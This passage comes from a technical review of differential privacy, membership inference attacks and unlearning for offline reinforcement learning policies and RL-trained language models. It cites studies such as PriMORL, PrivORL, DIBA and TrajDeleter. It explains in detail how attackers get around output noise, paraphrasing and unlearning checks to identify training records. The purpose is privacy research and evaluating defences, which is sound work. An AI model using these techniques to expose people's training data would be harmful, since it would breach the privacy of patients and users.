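The actor and critic usually both train on the private records, so both need protection even if the developer publishes only the actor. If the developer adds noise only when training the critic, the actor still trains directly on the recorded states and can reveal them. Adding noise only to the actor's updates also fails, because one patient's record can change the critic and, through it, the actor's gradients for all the other patients. If each network is trained privately with an epsilon of 3, the simplest calculation, adding the two values, gives 6 for the pair.

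An agent's choices affect what it observes next, as Gomrokchi notes. Suppose a policy learns from patient 17, who responds badly to 200 mg, and gives patient 18 150 mg instead. Without patient 17, patient 18's record would also have been different. Comparing two datasets that differ in one record therefore no longer describes what happens when one person is absent.

The definition can instead compare training with and without patient 17's participation and let all later data change. If every version of the policy is private with respect to patient 17, the dose for patient 18 is a later use of a private policy. Zhao and colleagues' prompt-level guarantee for language models handles self-generated answers in a similar way.

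### Central, joint and local guarantees

Everything so far has been *central* differential privacy, in which the developer holds the raw records and releases a private result. Research on policies that learn while interacting with users often uses joint or local privacy instead. These make different assumptions about what an attacker can see:

| Guarantee | Who sees the raw record | What the attacker may see | Does it hold if the developer publishes the policy? |
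|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The developer | The released weights | Yes, if it covers the weights |
| Joint | The developer | The actions given to all the other users | Not necessarily |
| Local | Only the user | Everything the developer receives | Yes |

Joint differential privacy lets a patient's own treatment depend fully on that patient's data. It limits only what other patients' treatments reveal about that patient. A system that kept a detailed note on each patient and consulted it only when treating that patient would satisfy the definition, but publishing weights that contained the notes would expose every patient's data.

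Some jointly private methods would still allow the policy to be published safely, because they calculate it entirely from statistics to which they have already added noise. A developer would have to check the proof to tell whether a method works this way, since the term "jointly private" also covers methods that don't.

With local privacy, each user's device randomises the record before sending it. The policy is trained only on these randomised records, so the privacy guarantee also covers its published weights, and even someone who steals the replay buffer gets only randomised records. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this a stronger notion for users who don't trust the party collecting the data. But local privacy requires far more noise. For a simple average over $n$ people, adding noise to every record leaves about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much error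 as adding it once to the result, or about 55 times as much for 3,070 people, the number of patients in the sepsis study.

### Private training from recorded data

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, Qiao and Wang protect one trajectory and release the policy, so their guarantee is central and holds after publication. One of their two algorithms is for problems with finite sets of states and actions. It counts how often each action occurred in each state at each step, and how often each possible next state followed. It adds noise to the counts, adjusts them to make them consistent, and uses them to estimate what each action leads to. It then plans a policy that avoids actions with uncertain results.

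The parameter $\rho$ measures privacy and converts to epsilon. The noise in each count has variance $2H/\rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For a seven-day stay ($H = 7$) and $\rho = 0.1$ (an epsilon of about 2.2 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$), the standard deviation is about 12. This noise hardly matters for a dose given 1,000 times in a particular state, but it makes a count of five meaningless.

When a count falls below a cutoff, the method also ignores it and treats every next state as equally likely. With 100 states, ten doses and a 5% chance that the error estimates fail, the cutoff is about 141 patients. If the 3,070 sepsis patients were spread evenly, each combination of state and dose would have about three patients on a given day. Real patients cluster in common states, but most combinations would probably still fall below the cutoff.

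Qiao and Wang report almost no loss of performance on a medium-sized dataset, based on theory and simulations. In their theory, more data helps because the error caused by privacy shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling error. But both algorithms require the problem to fit a table or a linear formula, which excludes neural networks like the sepsis policy.

**Protecting the clinician.** To protect the decision-maker, Sharma and colleagues, in *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for sequences of decisions that many experts would have made. For the beginning of a trajectory, they add up the probability that each expert would have chosen the same actions in the same states:

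$$\text{count} = \sum_i \prod_j \pi_i(a_j \mid s_j).$$

If each of 100 clinicians has a 90% chance of giving the recorded dose on any day, about 73 would match the record on all of the first three days and about 48 on all of the first seven. The method adds noise to this count. When the noisy count is above a threshold, the method trains on that part of the trajectory without further noise. It trains on the rest with DP-SGD and clips the gradients separately for each expert.

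This combination performed better than DP-SGD alone in several standard tasks, but it seems to need a great many experts. Suppose the method examines 100 seven-day trajectories with an epsilon of 5 and a delta of $10^{-5}$ for this stage, and every expert assigns each dose a probability of at least 5%. The threshold is then about 3,800, far above any count 100 clinicians could reach. The method would suit an advertising platform with thousands of advertisers much better than a hospital.

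The assumption about minimum probabilities is also awkward in medicine, since a clinician may rule out some doses for a given patient. Sharma and colleagues call it purely technical and hope to remove it. They also state that their guarantee doesn't protect patients. The method uses a patient's recorded states without noise wherever enough clinicians would have agreed on the treatment.

**Training in a private simulator.** Rio and colleagues protect whole trajectories with a method called PriMORL. It first uses private gradient descent to train several neural networks that predict the next state and the reward. It then trains an actor and a critic entirely in the environment these networks simulate. Because this second step uses no real records, it adds no further privacy loss, and the developer can publish both the actor and the critic.

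Training several networks on the same data normally multiplies the privacy loss. PriMORL avoids this by treating them as one large network and limiting the norm of their combined gradient to $C$. The drawback is that each of the $N$ networks gets a limit of only $C/\sqrt{N}$.

These are the average total rewards, compared with those of a non-private method called MOPO:

| Task | MOPO, no privacy | PriMORL, weaker guarantee | PriMORL, stronger guarantee |
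|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 796 | 817 (ε = 22.3) | 779 (ε = 5.1) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 976 | 816 (ε = 85.0) | 758 (ε = 8.2) |
| Swinging the pole up first | 805 | 772 (ε = 94.2) | 698 (ε = 17.0) |

Five of the six epsilons are 6.9 or higher, so they set no limit on the TPR at a 0.1% FPR. The sixth, 5.1 for Pendulum, allows a TPR of up to about 16%.

Even these results took 30,000 trajectories per task. In a harder task, making a half cheetah run, with only 2,003 trajectories, a $\sigma$ of 0.001 cut the total reward from about 8,800 to 3,700. Rio and colleagues could not obtain a reasonable epsilon on that task. They argue that much larger datasets would help, because each update could then use enough trajectories to average out the noise while still drawing only a tiny share of the data. The sepsis study, with 3,070 patients, is closer in size to the half-cheetah dataset than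 to the 30,000-trajectory ones.

They also argue that a large epsilon may be adequate in practice, since a real attacker would have to reconstruct a whole trajectory from the policy and a little side information. This argument is reasonable for reconstruction but not for membership inference, where the attacker already has the trajectory. They did not run any attacks on their policies.

**Training on synthetic data.** *PrivORL* adds the privacy noise before policy training, while training a data generator. The generator is a diffusion model, which produces data by gradually refining random noise. *PrivORL* first trains it on public data from similar tasks, then fine-tunes it on the private records with DP-SGD and uses it to generate synthetic transitions or trajectories. Any policy and critic trained only on the synthetic data inherit the privacy guarantee.

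These are average scores over three offline training methods, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Task | Real data | Transitions, ε = 10 | Transitions, ε = 1 | Trajectories, ε = 10 | Trajectories, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 79 | 69 | 52 | 42 | 30 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 23 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Half cheetah | 53 | 44 | 30 | Not tested | Not tested |

Protecting trajectories reduced performance far more than protecting transitions. In the mazes, trajectory protection at an epsilon of 10 gave a lower score than transition protection at an epsilon of 1. Using the private records still improved performance. With one training method, policies scored below 8 in every maze when the generator was trained only on public data, and between 70 and 91 after private fine-tuning on transitions at an epsilon of 10.

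*PrivORL* had few trajectories in its datasets, so it cut long ones into shorter pieces to create more data points. This weakens its trajectory results if each piece counts as a separate record, because the stated epsilon then protects only a single piece and not the whole trajectory.

Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary. Qiao and Wang replace one trajectory with another, whereas Rio and colleagues add or remove one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an epsilon of 5.1 under the add-or-remove definition could be as much as 10.2 under the replacement definition.

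### Attacks on privately trained models

*PrivORL* reports a white-box membership test on the diffusion model that generates the data, not on a policy, and only for the version that protects transitions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 9% to 13% of members in the mazes and 86% in the other two tasks when the model was trained without differential privacy. With an epsilon of 1 or 10, it found 0.6% to 1.9%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

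This is good evidence that the attack failed against the private generators. Policies trained on their output should be at least as safe, because the differential privacy guarantee also applies to them. But the result doesn't show how much a policy trained directly on the real records would have leaked, or how much adding noise during that training would have reduced the leakage.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of the noise. File names in an example command published with *PrivORL* suggest that the non-private generator trained for 300 passes over 1,000 records, whereas the private ones trained for five passes. If so, much of the non-private generator's leakage may have come from the extra passes.

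*Leaky Students* tested private training more directly, by attacking the trained language model itself. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of about 8. The attacker's eight reference models were trained with the same private method, which made the comparison fair.

| Subject | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, private training | Benchmark gain, ordinary training | Benchmark gain, private training |
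|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.49 | 5.00 points | 1.67 points |
| Medical questions | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.98 points | 0.04 points |
| Programming | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.57 points | 0.07 points |

The private version also trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights. That change alone lowered the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.79, so clipping and noise account for only the rest of the reduction. For medical questions and programming, the private model barely improved on the one it started from, so it had learned little that an attack could detect. The mathematics result is more encouraging, because the model kept a third of its improvement and the attack still did no better than chance.

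The attack used token probabilities, not gradients or activations. An epsilon of 8 doesn't rule out a much better attack on the same weights. Delta was also fairly large, at one divided by the number of training records. If the mathematics model trained on 512 problems, as a similar run in the same paper did, delta was about 0.2%. That alone would allow an attack to find 0.2% of members with no false positives.

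## Regularisation, output noise and unlearning

Developers who can't accept the performance loss from differential privacy often try defences that reduce performance less, but none of these guarantees a limit on what an attack can achieve. Once the weights are public, a defence helps only if it changed the weights, because an attacker can leave out anything that only alters the policy's inputs or outputs.

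| Defence | Does it change the weights? | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, dropout during training, early stopping, a penalty on drift | Yes | Look for the traces that remain |
| Noise, rounding, random decoding, paraphrasing | No | Run the network without them |
| Image jitter, dropout during use | No | Submit the original image and switch dropout off |
| Unlearning | Yes | Look for the traces that remain, and compare with older weights if they are public |

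### Training that fits the records less closely

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each update, so that no small group of units can specialise in one record. Early stopping ends training before the model learns the quirks of its data. All three tend to narrow the gap in loss between members and non-members, which weakens attacks that use a simple loss threshold.

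A narrower gap doesn't always mean that the weights contain less information. Suppose a policy has a single weight $w$, which is also the action it takes in one particular state, and it trains on $n$ actions recorded in that state. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\sum_i (w-a_i)^2 + \lambda w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{n+\lambda}.$$

If the recorded actions vary independently with a variance of 1, the average squared error is $2/(n+\lambda)$ lower on members than on new records. With ten records, the gap is 0.20 without weight decay and 0.10 with $\lambda = 10$. But the second policy's weight is always exactly half the first's, so an attacker who knows $\lambda$ can recover the first weight by doubling the second. In a large network, weight decay also affects which solution training finds and may well remove some information, but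 the size of the gap doesn't show how much.

In offline reinforcement learning, "regularisation" can also mean keeping the policy close to the recorded data. TD3PlusBC, one of the training methods that Gong and colleagues used, maximises

$$c\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2,$$

where $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term rewards the policy for copying the recorded action $a$, so this kind of regularisation probably makes members easier to detect.

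There is some evidence that a smaller gap helps on average. Liu and colleagues ran their RLVR attack, DIBA, on two further sets of mathematics problems, each with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. In one set, a 3-billion-parameter model finished training with an average reward of 0.78 on members and 0.46 on non-members, and DIBA identified the members almost perfectly. In the other, which contained reworded and more complex problems, the rewards were 0.67 and 0.57, and detection was much weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the model already scored about 12 points higher on the first set's members when training began.

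For a single prompt, the absence of a gap is weak reassurance, since even the never-learned prompts left some trace under GRPO.

### Penalising drift from the pre-RL checkpoint

RLVR has its own form of regularisation, the penalty with strength $\beta$ that pulls the model back towards its pre-RL checkpoint. This should weaken both traces that DIBA measures, since a model that stays close to the checkpoint can't change its success rate or wording much.

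A simplified calculation suggests that the penalty has to be very strong to do this. If the model's answer to a prompt is again a single choice between right and wrong, GRPO's average push towards success is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as before. The penalty's average pull in the other direction works out as $\beta(p-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the success rate before RLVR. Training settles where the two are equal:

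$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \beta\,(p-p_0).$$

For a prompt that the model originally solved a quarter of the time, the success rate can rise to 99.4% with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and to about 71% even with a $\beta$ of 1. Real answers consist of many tokens, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Liu and colleagues tried values up to 0.1. Before RLVR, the average reward was 0.42 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.43 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

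| Model | $\beta$ | Average reward | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 7.3% |
| GRPO, 3B | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| GRPO, 3B | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.6% |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 8.4% |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 12.1% |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 12.2% |
| DAPO, 3B | 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 15.4% |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 12.8% |
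| DAPO, 3B | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 15.1% |

In two of the three cases, the stronger penalty lowered the reward and left detection roughly unchanged. For the larger model trained with GRPO, the share of members found even rose, though this could be chance because there were so few test prompts.

Detection fell clearly only for the smaller model trained with GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in learning, with the reward dropping to near its original level. But by their own figures, the model kept about three-quarters of its improvement at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and just under half at 0.1. A moderate penalty may therefore offer some real protection to some models, though this result comes from one model and a small test, and the larger model showed no similar drop in detection.

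### Stopping early

The loss in task success from early stopping is easier to predict. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, the AUC of an attack on OpenVLA's movements rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the first 1,000 fine-tuning steps, when the robot completed 60% of its tasks. Later in training, the AUC was about 0.92 and the robot completed around 70%. Stopping at 1,000 steps would have lowered task success by about ten percentage points and still left a fairly strong attack.

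OpenVLA's training already included two ordinary precautions: randomly altering the training images, and training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The attacks succeeded anyway, probably because training repeated a few hundred demonstrations many times.

RLVR may leave more room for early stopping, since DIBA was near chance early in training. A developer could stop when the model starts to do better on training problems than on held-out ones. This would at least avoid the part of training that adds the most evidence about individual prompts and improves general performance the least, but it has not been shown to stop a stronger attack.

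### Changing what the policy outputs

The robot study tested five defences on OpenVLA without retraining it:

- **Action noise:** the developer adds random noise to each movement.
- **Rounding:** the developer rounds each movement to a coarse grid.
- **Random decoding:** the model samples its action tokens instead of always choosing the likeliest.
- **Image jitter:** the developer randomly crops the camera image, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise to it.
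- **Dropout during use:** the model switches off random units each time it chooses a movement.

Noise and rounding reduced the leak but badly damaged the robot's performance, because the attack and tasks such as grasping a cup both rely on small differences between movements. If movements run from −1 to 1, the finest grid tested, with steps of 0.5, leaves only five possible values, and the coarsest, with steps of 2, turns almost every movement into zero. Strong image jitter could also make the robot fail at its tasks.

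The other two defences, random decoding and dropout, did better. Random decoding lowered the attack's AUC to 0.85 while the robot completed 72% to 74% of its tasks. Dropout lowered the AUC to 0.72 while the robot completed 67.2% of its tasks. Higher dropout rates harmed performance more.

These tests covered attacks based on movements, and the AUC of 0.72 is for single transitions. A defence tested on single transitions may do little to protect a whole demonstration. Under the same simplified assumptions used for the undefended model, averaging over 20 steps would raise the AUC from 0.72 to above 0.99.

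An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can also average out much of the randomness. If the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.01. An attacker with the weights doesn't need to do this, because dropout is normally switched off when a network is in use and they can just run the model as usual.

Liu and colleagues tested similar defences for language models and found that adding noise to the model's probabilities barely affected DIBA. At the strongest setting of one method, private decoding, the AUC for the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.71 under GRPO and rose from 0.83 to 0.84 under DAPO.

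Changing the text worked better. In one defence, a program introduced small errors, such as swapped letters and missing punctuation. In the other, a second language model paraphrased each answer without changing the final result. These are the AUCs:

| Released text | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| With character errors, stronger setting | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
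| Paraphrased | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The character errors made the text much less fluent. Paraphrasing looks far more practical, but it keeps the final answers the same and so doesn't change the success rate. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could rely on the success rate and ignore the wording, and might well do better than the results in the table.

Paraphrasing also leaves the model unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, it hides evidence only from someone who sees the released text. For an output defence to work after the weights are published, the developer would have to train a new policy on the altered outputs and release that one instead, which neither study tested.

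### Removing a trajectory after training

A patient may ask a hospital to delete their data after a policy has learned from it. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on particular records. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without them. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which is much faster but does not guarantee that the records' influence is gone.

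TrajDeleter, by Gong and colleagues, is an approximate unlearning method for offline reinforcement learning. It works in two phases and treats a trajectory as forgotten if the policy performs worse in that trajectory's states.

The *forgetting* phase lowers the value of the policy's actions in the states to be forgotten and raises it everywhere else. If $D_f$ is the set of trajectories to remove and $D_m$ is the rest, the policy $\pi'$ is trained to maximise

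$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_m}\big[Q(s,\pi'(s))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\big[Q(s,\pi'(s))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ (1 in the main experiments) sets how strongly to forget. This takes 8,000 steps.

The *convergence* phase repairs the damage over another 2,000 steps by fitting the new value function to the original one on the remaining trajectories and updating the policy to match. Without this phase, the average total reward on Hopper would have been about 1,300 lower, out of roughly 3,400.

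Gong and colleagues removed 1% or 5% of the trajectories and used their own membership test, TrajAuditor, to check the result. These are the shares of removed trajectories that the test still flagged as members, averaged over six training methods:

| Method | Hopper | Half cheetah | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 74% | 49% | 60% |
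| Further training with random rewards for the removed data | 52% | 28% | 33% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

TrajDeleter took just over three minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining, and the average total rewards differed by at most 2.2%. It failed with one training method, PLAS-P, where the test still flagged 40% to 61% of the removed trajectories on Hopper and the walker. Gong and colleagues suggest that the test may be the cause, since it was also less accurate on ordinary PLAS-P agents.

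### Why passing the test doesn't prove removal

TrajDeleter's forgetting phase lowers the same values that TrajAuditor compares, so TrajDeleter may pass TrajAuditor's test without removing much else. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of forgetting is only as reliable as the test.

The forgetting phase may lower a trajectory's value too far. Suppose agents that trained on a trajectory give it an average value of 0.50, and agents that never saw it give 0.45. If TrajDeleter lowers the value to 0.10, TrajAuditor will call the trajectory a non-member, because 0.10 is far from 0.50. But an attacker who knows that unseen trajectories score about 0.45 would recognise 0.10 as a sign of deletion. There is a hint of this in the results for Hopper agents trained with TD3PlusBC, where TrajAuditor flagged 7% to 10% of the removed trajectories as members after retraining without them,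 and none after TrajDeleter.

Deleted records can also keep influencing the weights after TrajDeleter is applied. During the forgetting phase, the value function, or critic, continues to train on the full dataset, including the trajectories meant to be deleted. The convergence phase then copies values from the original value function, which learned from those trajectories too. A developer who publishes the critic after using TrajDeleter would therefore release the network that these two steps affect most.

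In medicine, teaching a policy to choose worse actions in a deleted patient's states could also make its recommendations worse for later patients with similar readings. Similar records in the remaining data should counteract this, but there may be few such records for an unusual illness.

The choice of test also matters a lot in research on other kinds of models. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes the basic membership test used in most unlearning papers as far from the state of the art. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compared such a test with U-LiRA, a version of LiRA that makes a separate decision rule for each record. U-LiRA was far more accurate against every unlearning method tested. Using U-LiRA, the paper also found that unlearning can make some records easier to identify.

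More recent work uses stronger tests. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports AUCs close to 0.5 against LiRA and another strong attack, RMIA. But both attacks use only the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could learn from the weights.

Unlearning can't withdraw original weights that are already public. An attacker can test the old version or compare it with the new one, even if the new one was perfectly retrained. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) studied this comparison for records that were never deleted. A measure based on both versions of a model identified members better than the confidence of either version alone, so one person's deletion request may expose other people who stayed in the data.

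Researchers have also begun to study unlearning for language-model agents, which complete tasks through a series of steps. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) mixes the trajectories to be forgotten into reinforcement learning with a penalised reward, so that the agent is less likely to repeat them. The method worked on simulated household tasks and online shopping. But an agent that no longer repeats a trajectory may still contain evidence of having been trained on it.

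### Testing a defence fairly

The attacker in a fair test has to know how the defence works and adapt to it. An attacker with the weights would get around output noise or paraphrasing by running the network without it. Against regularisation, they would train their reference models with the same settings as the target, as *Leaky Students* did when it tested private training. Against TrajDeleter, they would run the method on reference agents trained on the trajectory and compare the results with agents never trained on it.

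The test also needs about 3,000 non-members, with no false positives among them, to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a defence meant to protect trajectories, these must be 3,000 separate trajectories, far more than most robot datasets contain. The robot study reports only AUC for its defences, so it doesn't show whether dropout protects the demonstrations that are easiest to identify.

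Attack results should be reported with the policy's task performance, because an untrained policy leaks nothing. A useful comparison is an undefended policy whose training was stopped early. Against an attacker who sees only OpenVLA's movements, dropout at inference gave 67% task success and an attack AUC of 0.72, compared with 60% and 0.80 for early stopping. Once the weights are public, early stopping protects privacy better, because the attacker can switch off dropout and raise the AUC back to about 0.92, whereas the same attack on the early checkpoint would still reach only 0.80.
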